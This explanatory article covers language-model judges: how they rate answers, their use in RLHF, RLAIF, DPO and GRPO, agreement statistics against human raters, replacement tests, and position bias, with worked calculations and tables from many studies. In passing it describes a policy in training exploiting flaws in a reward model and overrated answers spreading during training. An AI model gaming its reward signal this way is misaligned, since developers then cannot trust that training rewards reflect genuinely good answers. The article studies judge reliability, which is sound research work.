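# Language model judges compared with human raters: agreement, systematic biases, and their effect on models trained on AI feedback

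## How language models rate other models' answers

A language model judge is a language model used to rate text, most often the answers of other language models. It takes a question and one or more answers and returns a choice, a score, or a yes or no on some criterion. People used to do nearly all of this rating. Older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these counts miss much of what makes open-ended writing good or bad.

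Because human rating is slow and expensive, language model judges now do much of this work. They help rank models, label training data and supply the reward in training, so their mistakes can carry over into other models. High agreement with human raters doesn't establish whether a model trained on a judge's verdicts will pick up the judge's errors.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example of the procedure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Answer A comes from LLaMA-13B, a model without conversational training, and repeats "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Answer B comes from Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, and includes a short paragraph on each of interest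 rates, inflation and employment.

A human rater reads the question and both answers and picks one. On Chatbot Arena, the public website that Zheng and colleagues built to collect such votes, users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote by personal preference. They learn which models they compared only after voting. Paid annotators more often work from instructions that name a quality to look for, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. If several people rate the same pair, the developer also has to combine their votes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes keeping only the majority's choice from keeping the percentage of raters who chose each answer.

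The judge, here GPT-4, receives everything as one block of text. It begins with instructions to act impartially, consider factors such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the answers, and give an explanation before deciding. The two conversations follow, labelled A and B. The judge returns a short explanation and a letter (A, B, or C for a tie) in a fixed format that a program can extract. In this case GPT-4 criticised A as repetitive, called B "relevant and accurate", and rated B more helpful.

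B's first point, that mortgage rates rise when the Fed buys bonds, is backwards, since such purchases tend to push interest rates down. Choosing B still looks right because A is close to useless, and many human raters would have missed the error too. But a preference label records only which answer won, not the reasoning behind the choice, so the mistake doesn't appear in the data.

### Forms of rating

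The bond example is a pairwise choice. Some prompts require the judge to pick a winner, some allow a tie, and some split ties into "both good" and "both bad". Gu and colleagues report that judges agree with people more when comparing answers than when scoring them. But comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred.

Direct scoring needs only one call per answer. With Zheng and colleagues' prompt, the judge sees a single answer, writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. They caution that these scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Both direct scoring and pairwise comparison can include a reference solution, which helps most where the judge might get the problem wrong. In a test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14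 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

A rubric splits the verdict into separate criteria, each with a weight. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use a common formula for turning the marks into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. A rubric for the bond question might give 5 points for explaining that mortgage rates tend to fall, 3 for three distinct examples, 2 for connecting them to daily life, and −2 for repetition. Answer B would get 5 points out of 10, a reward of 0.5, and answer A would get −0.2. A rubric like this catches the interest-rate mistake if it includes a criterion for it and the judge marks that criterion correctly.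 A language model may write the criteria as well as mark answers against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a model to write the criteria from the question and a reference answer, and to sort them into essential, important, optional and pitfall items.

A reward model returns a bare number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and fit the result to preference labels. The fit normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

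$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

### From human feedback to AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together in four steps.

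1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, so that it follows instructions.
2. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and human raters choose between them. Comparing answers is much easier for people than writing an ideal one.
3. Developers train a reward model on the resulting preference labels.
4. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1 discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

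Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes who does the choosing in step 2. Let $p$ be the probability that answer 1 is the better of the two. The reward model learns by making this quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

With a single human rater, $p$ is 1 or 0. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took it from a language model instead. Their prompt ended where the model had to name the preferred answer, and they read off the probabilities of the next token being "1" or "2". They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, which might give 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. The reward model fits such a pair best when $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ equals 0.6, a score gap of about 0.4, and the remaining steps are unchanged. If the judge's 0.6 should have been 0.4, the reward model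 still fits 0.6 and learns the wrong order.

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling by people. Human evaluators liked policies trained on the two kinds of labels about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model, because it learns from the early policy's answers and becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In this direct version, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

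RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm, at a time when RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. Instead, they used a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain language. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using these principles, and was then trained on the rewrites. Next it wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The reward model learned from these choices and from human labels for helpfulness, so the original RLAIF still relied partly on human feedback. Bai and colleagues acknowledged choosing the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes.

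Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The labels can come from people or from a judge, and Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubric marks can also be used once they are converted into preferences.

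Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and scores each one. The training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

### What developers do now

At least one leading developer, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has stopped using the conventional reward model. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates tasks that a simple program can check, such as code with test cases, from tasks that are hard to verify. For hard-to-verify tasks, developers traditionally collected extensive human annotations and trained a reward model on them. DeepSeek instead used rubrics and had the model in training act as the judge. The same network wrote and evaluated the answers, and reinforcement learning (with GRPO) trained both abilities together. People still contributed what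 the report calls a "minimal set of diverse human annotations". The report describes the scoring as "highly robust" but gives no agreement figures alongside that description.

Anthropic's published account is less specific. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, so Anthropic still uses some human labels. It also mentions synthetic data from other models, and post-training that aims at the values in a written constitution. Its description of the training process doesn't separate human feedback from model feedback, so readers can't tell from it how much of the reward came from each.

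Grading is much cheaper with a small model and a simpler procedure. Plesner and colleagues report that grading 1,000 medical tasks costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 marking one criterion at a time, and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B marking up to three at once with less reasoning.

### Noise, bias and what an error does

A developer can use a judge's verdict to rank models, to label or filter training data, or to reward a model during training. The effect of an error depends on the use. In a ranking, an error misinforms readers but changes no model unless someone acts on the result. In a training set, the data is fixed, so people can audit and relabel it. If nobody does, a reward model trained on the data can learn the pattern behind the error and apply it to answers the judge never rated.

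A judge is riskiest when its verdicts serve as the training reward, because they then influence which answers the model produces next. The model tries many answers during training, and the ones the judge overrates become more common, so a flaw that starts in one answer in a hundred can become common. Testing the judge on a fixed set of answers before training can easily miss this.

It also matters a great deal whether a judge's errors consistently favor one model. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 500 of 1,000 questions and model B's on the other 500. A judge that gets 200 questions wrong at random (noise) will move about 100 wins from A to B and about 100 from B to A, leaving each with 500, give or take a dozen or so. If a second judge also gets 200 wrong, but always by choosing the longer answer (bias), and B's answers are always longer, the count becomes 300 to 700. Both judges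 agree with people on 80% of the questions, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them. Asking 10,000 questions would bring the first judge's result to within about half a percentage point of the truth but wouldn't make the second's any more accurate.

Random errors in a judge's verdicts still weaken the training signal. If people prefer one answer nine times in ten, and a judge flips a fifth of the verdicts at random, the labels favour that answer only 74% of the time, and the score gap that the reward model learns shrinks by about half. The preferred answer still scores higher, and more labels can make up for the weaker signal. A bias that adds two points to every answer's score has no effect on pairwise choices or on training with GRPO, where only differences between answers to the same prompt count. Biases are harmful when they favour some answers to a prompt over others for reasons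 people wouldn't endorse.

Plesner and colleagues found that judges with similar agreement scores can have very different effects on the models trained with them. They trained small Qwen3 models with a range of judges and compared each judge's marks with those of much stronger models. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with Gemma produced one of the better models, while training with Qwen3 8B produced models that scored lower than before training. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since very weak judges could also do harm. The study did not establish which kinds of error made the difference. Its reference marks came from three frontier models, and human experts checked only 50 of the criteria.

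## How often judges agree with human raters

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which a judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two raters who each pick the better answer by tossing a coin will agree on about half of all pairs.

Cohen's kappa takes that chance level out:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept its own overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

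Suppose a judge and a person each mark answers as acceptable or not, and agree on 85% of them. If both accept half the answers, expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If both accept 80%, expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. The 85% is less impressive in the second case because the person accepts 80% of the answers, so a judge that accepted everything would agree 80% of the time.

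When raters give scores, researchers often use rank correlation instead. Spearman's version ranks the answers by each rater's scores and compares the ranks. If no scores are tied,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$. With five answers, a judge that swaps the person's top two and matches the rest gets 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A judge that gives every answer one point more than the person does still gets a perfect 1, even though it will let more answers through if a developer keeps everything above a fixed mark.

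### Ties and the 80% figure

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered them. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 questions, for a total of about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie.

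On the opening questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 and a person chose the same winner 85% of the time, and two people did so 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures drop to 66% and 63%, and chance agreement drops from 50% to 33% because there are three possible verdicts instead of two.

The fall in agreement comes from comparisons with ties. Of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, both picked a winner in 859, and they picked the same one in about 730 of those (85%). In the other 484, at least one of them called a tie, and they agreed in only about 155 (roughly a third), where both did.

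Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges, because a judge that picks a winner only on easy pairs can score almost as well as one that also decides hard pairs. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched users 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 matched them 54% of the time with ties included. Without ties, the figures are 87% and 83%. The gap narrows mostly because GPT-3.5 had fewer firm verdicts to count. Of roughly 3,060 comparisons for each judge, 1,567 remained for GPT-3.5 and 1,944 for GPT-4.

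Agreement depends heavily on how easy the pairs are to judge. Even with ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one model was far better. MT-Bench includes many lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. In RLAIF, the two answers usually come from the same policy, so agreement is probably closer to 70%.

Some of the disagreement was over close calls. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have contained points that people had missed, or may have been persuasive just because they were fluent.

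### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments during March and April 2026 from 21 judges, which came from nine providers and were released between April 2024 and March 2026. Besides agreement, they measured whether each judge repeated its verdicts and whether it favoured answers because of their position or length.

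The researchers tested the judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs from maths, coding, creative writing and analysis, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Every judge got the same pairwise prompt. The researchers turned off or reduced the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may understate how well these models judge when they reason first.

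RewardBench's standard loading script always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label is always "first". This makes kappa meaningless, because a judge that picks the chosen answer 95% of the time also has a chance agreement of 95%, which gives a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues randomised the order, which raised the kappas to between 0.616 and 0.898.

These are the kappas for eight of the 21 judges:

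| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The judges' ranking also differs between the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge in the top three on every benchmark.

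Some of these changes in rank mean little. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error on each MT-Bench kappa is about 0.014 by a rough calculation, and neighbouring judges are on average less than 0.01 apart, so many of the middle places could easily change with a different sample of questions. The fall of Llama 3.3 70B is much larger, from within 0.05 of the best judge on MT-Bench to almost 0.6 behind on JudgeBench. An MT-Bench score is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

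Norman and colleagues' main claim, which they call "kappa deflation", is that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by about 34 to 41 percentage points. They base this on MT-Bench, where every judge's raw agreement exceeds its kappa by that much. But their raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, and their kappa apparently includes them.

Norman and colleagues don't state that their kappa covers ties, but the arithmetic is strong evidence that it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro has raw agreement of 0.849 with ties left out. Correcting for chance would lower that to 0.70 if people and the judge each chose either answer about half the time, or to 0.77 if there were three equally common verdicts. Both are well above the reported kappa of 0.511. With a chance level of one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.67, which is almost what Zheng and colleagues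 found for GPT-4 with ties included. If the kappa does cover ties, about half of the 34-point gap between 0.849 and 0.511 comes from including them and the other half from correcting for chance.

RewardBench is useful for checking kappa against raw agreement because its labels contain no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 there should correspond to a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported kappa is 0.898. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a clearly lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two judges that both match the labels more than 95% of the time must have nearly the same level of chance agreement, so kappa and raw agreement can't have been calculated on the same items there either.

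Balanced labels lower chance agreement, which in the worked example was 0.5 with an even split and 0.68 with an uneven one. Norman and colleagues claim the opposite when they also attribute MT-Bench's large gap to its balanced labels. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but kappa has to be computed on the same comparisons as the raw agreement figure.

With chance agreement at one third, GPT-4's 66% agreement with people in the 2023 results is a kappa of about 0.49. People agreed with each other 63% of the time on the opening questions and 67% on the follow-ups, which is a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. The best judges of early 2026 score about the same. OpenAI's newer models have become much better at identifying correct answers, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scoring 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. But their agreement with the human preferences in MT-Bench has hardly changed,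 at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

### People's agreement with each other as a ceiling

The likeliest reason for the standstill is that people disagree among themselves. No single verdict can satisfy two people who want different answers.

The highest agreement a judge can reach with human raters can be a little above the rate at which two people agree, because a judge can side with the majority every time. If each person has an 89% chance of choosing the more popular answer on any pair, two people agree about 81% of the time, as they did on MT-Bench without ties, and a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with 89% of votes. If people are instead unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 81% of the time, but no judge can do better than 81%. The real maximum is somewhere between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% could not have been much higher. A judge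 can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment than they do.

The less human raters agree with each other, the less a judge can agree with them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with chatbots on three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing to a prospective employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit given initials. GPT-5 scored the results. To check its scores, three people scored 54 submissions from each task with the same rubric.

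Morabito and colleagues concluded that GPT-5, used as a judge, agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, since both sets of correlations average about 0.30. GPT-5's rank correlation with the average human score was 0.575 for pictures, 0.171 for messages and 0.156 for funny phrases. The human raters' correlations with each other were 0.387, 0.280 and 0.226.

That comparison flatters the judge. The human figures compare one person with another, while the judge's figures compare it with an average of three people, which is less noisy and so easier to match. If single raters correlate at $r$ with each other, a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of three at about $\sqrt{3}\,r/\sqrt{1+2r}$. This gives a fairer standard:

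| Task | One person with another | A fourth person with the average of three (calculated) | GPT-5 with the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Message | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Funny phrases | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

GPT-5 agreed with human raters at least as well as another person did on the picture task, which has a target to compare against, and about half as well on the other two tasks. With 54 submissions per task, the correlations are uncertain by about ±0.14, so GPT-5's lower agreement on those two tasks is likely but not certain.

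A broad label such as "harmlessness" can cover both easy and difficult judgments. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, compared preferences derived from GPT-4 Turbo's scores with the choices of three people, who could not call a tie. Agreement was 75.4% for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness on RMB's pairs, and 74.8% and 89.1% on pairs from RewardBench. The paper attributes the higher harmlessness figure to RewardBench's pairing of a refusal with a harmful answer. RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless and one handles the request better. People and models agree more easily on whether an answer is dangerous than on the best way to decline.

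### Correctness and taste

Disagreement between a judge and a human label means different things for correctness and for taste. If they disagree about a sum, one of them is wrong, possibly the label, whereas a disagreement about which joke is funnier may involve no mistake. In the bond example, a better judge would have detected the backwards claim about mortgage rates and so agreed less often with raters who missed it.

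People don't always agree on whether an answer is correct, though. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, using the flashcard's own answer as a reference. All ten marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians marked the answers to each remaining question, and a tenth physician settled disagreements. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. The same physicians barely agreed on how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.208 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles many raters and graded scales.

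Philipp and colleagues measured both judges and physicians by their agreement with a consensus of physicians. They compared each physician with the consensus of the others, which gave a kappa of 0.709. The best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, scored slightly lower, at 0.694. Comparing that score with the 0.612 for pairs of physicians would have wrongly made the judge seem better than a physician.

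These kappas don't reflect how often physicians and judges declined to mark an answer. Physicians could decline when an answer was outside their expertise, and did so more often on questions they found hard. Seven of the nine judges declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. A developer who uses such a judge gets a confident-looking label on nearly every item, including ones a doctor would have declined to mark.

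### The Alternative Annotator Test

An agreement score doesn't settle whether a judge can replace a human rater, because there is no natural cut-off for how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It compares the judge with each human rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard.

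1. At least three people label a random sample of items, typically 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people the judge matches, and what share the absent person matches. For numerical scores, the researcher uses distance from the others' scores instead.
3. The researcher counts the items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent person, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Items where they do equally well count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives two rates, $\rho^f$ for the judge and $\rho^h$ for the person.
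4. A one-sided t-test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person, and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

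Suppose the judge and an expert do equally well on 60 of 100 items, the expert does better on 25, and the judge does better on 15. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.75 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. The gap of 0.10 is within the allowance of 0.2, but the test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the judge doesn't win. With the same proportions on 200 items, the p-value would be about 0.01, low enough for the judge to win before the correction in step 5 is applied. A failure can therefore mean that the judge is worse than people or that the sample was too small to tell.

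Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

No model passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, even though Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did as well as people there. GPT-4o did at least as well as the absent expert on 77% of the items, including many ties, but it did not win against any of the three experts. These results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues compared two averages, while the newer test requires statistical evidence against each expert separately. The sample had only 120 items and about two experts per item, so the standard in step 2 was often a single other person.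 The experts' Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) was just 0.49, and Calderon and colleagues note that inconsistent raters make the test hard to pass. The failure is better read as a lack of evidence than as proof that GPT-4o was worse than an expert.

### Results for newer judges

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that works when different people label different items, as is common in preference data. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how disagreement changes, where disagreement is 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably less than 10%.

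They tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges include GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than any model in Norman and colleagues' study. When prompted to reason before deciding, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With each judge's best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because picking the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

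A newer or better model helps, but the task matters more. With at least one prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. Every judge passed on CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion or one about loneliness. Judges can fail even when people agree closely with each other. On the loneliness data, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel cut it to 0.57.

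People often agree so little on preferences between generated outputs, the closest match to AI feedback, that passing the test means almost nothing. Most of these datasets had a human alpha below 0.2. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref, one of the preference datasets that meets this threshold, has a human alpha of 0.28. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while either of the two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24.

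Some evidence suggests that, on tasks with correct answers, judges that pass the test are at least as accurate as the average human rater. The image dataset CIFAR-10H has both individual people's labels and established correct ones, and its human raters are right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

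### High agreement with a consistent lean

A judge can do well on all of these measures and still err mostly in one direction. In the earlier example, two judges each agreed with people on 80% of questions, but one made random errors and the other always erred towards the longer answer. Both have a kappa of 0.60. People chose the longer answer half the time and the biased judge chose it 70% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as for the other judge.

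A judge can agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other and still be systematically biased. Two people who disagree on a fifth of pairs may have different biases, which partly cancel out in a large pool of raters, but a single judge that labels 100,000 pairs applies the same biases to all of them. Human raters can also share a bias, and a judge that copies it will agree with them more often.

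Replacement tests can also hide a judge's disagreement with a minority of raters. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of raters in which a larger and a smaller group wanted different answers. A judge that followed the larger group passed at high rates, even though all its disagreements were with the smaller group. They suggest running the test separately within each group when this matters.

Bias has the most room to affect verdicts on near-ties. When people see no real difference between two answers but a judge must pick a winner, a slight preference for length or position can decide the verdict. Agreement figures that leave out ties skip these pairs, but a training set that forces a choice includes them. Researchers can detect a bias by sorting a judge's verdicts by some feature of the answers, such as which came first, and checking whether the errors mostly favour one side. Two of Norman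 and colleagues' judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but still clearly favoured one position.

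## Bias towards an answer's position

In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose the first answer, with the explanation that it was "more detailed". When the researchers swapped the answers and asked again, GPT-4 chose the other one, which now came first, with the same explanation. The answers themselves hadn't changed, so at least one verdict was wrong. This tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt is called position bias.

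### The swap test

To test for position bias, researchers show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge has to pick a winner, it can choose the same answer both times, the first position both times, or the second position both times. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which it chooses the first position twice, and $b$ the share on which it chooses the second position twice. The usual measures follow from these:

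- The flip rate is $a+b$, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the winner.
- Position consistency is $1-(a+b)$, the share on which the same answer wins in both orders.
- $|P(\text{first})-0.5|$ measures the overall lean, where $P(\text{first})$ is the share of all verdicts that go to the first position. It equals $|a-b|/2$, because a pair with a consistent winner adds one verdict to each position.

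The flip rate and the lean can differ sharply. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%, giving a flip rate of 53% and a lean of 0.256. With the article placed after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120B had rates of 11% and 12%. Its verdict depended on the order for almost a quarter of pairs, but its lean was only 0.005 because the two directions nearly cancelled out.

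The flip rate detects cases like GPT-OSS-120B's but doesn't show which position the judge favors. It also includes ordinary randomness, since a judge that sometimes changes its verdict when asked the same question twice will sometimes change it after a swap too. Position consistency has the same weaknesses, and a judge with a perfect score can still be inaccurate, for example if it always chooses the longer answer.

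Ties also distort $|P(\text{first})-0.5|$. If a judge favors neither position but calls 10% of comparisons a tie, each position wins 45% of the time, and the measure is 0.05 instead of 0.

### Close pairs

Judges are most affected by position when the two answers are about equally good. The largest study devoted to position bias, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges, using questions from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a software development benchmark. It used a regression to find which factors predicted position consistency.

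The quality gap between the answers predicted position bias far better than length did. On MT-Bench, removing the quality gap from the regression increased the unexplained variation by 25%, while removing answer length increased it by less than 0.1%. The length of the whole prompt wasn't a useful predictor. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the quality gap on MT-Bench, and much more on DevBench.

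The quality-gap result follows partly from how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They calculated a model's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counting each flipped pair as half a win, and defined the gap as the distance between that rate and 50%. A judge that flips often therefore pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes the gap look small. A gap of 0.4 is possible only if at least 80% of verdicts are consistent.

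Zheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion without this circularity. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 65% of pairs when GPT-3.5 had written both answers, and on 98.8% when GPT-3.5 had written one and the much weaker LLaMA-13B the other. Consistency also varied by type of question, at 86% for maths and coding but only 42% for writing and 36% for humanities.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose but can't find a difference in quality. The summaries in their study were nearly equal in length and very similar in content, and flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. However, the pairs that flipped were barely more similar to each other than the pairs that didn't. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since two summaries can use similar wording and still differ in quality, but the evidence for it is indirect.

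The favoured position also depends on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came last. Much of the apparent position bias of Claude-v1, one of the judges in the 2023 tests, was a preference for the name "Assistant A". It favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs, but on only 11% after Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants.

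### Older and newer judges

In the 2023 tests on near-identical answers, Claude-v1 was consistent on 24% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and GPT-4 on 65%. All three mostly favoured the first answer. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench in 2026 did much better. Their measured position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table gives results for six of these judges. Test–retest reliability measures how well a judge's verdicts match when it sees the same items again, and 1 means perfect agreement.

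| Judge | Released | Lean, $\lvert P(\text{first})-0.5\rvert$ | Flip rate | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Minimax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
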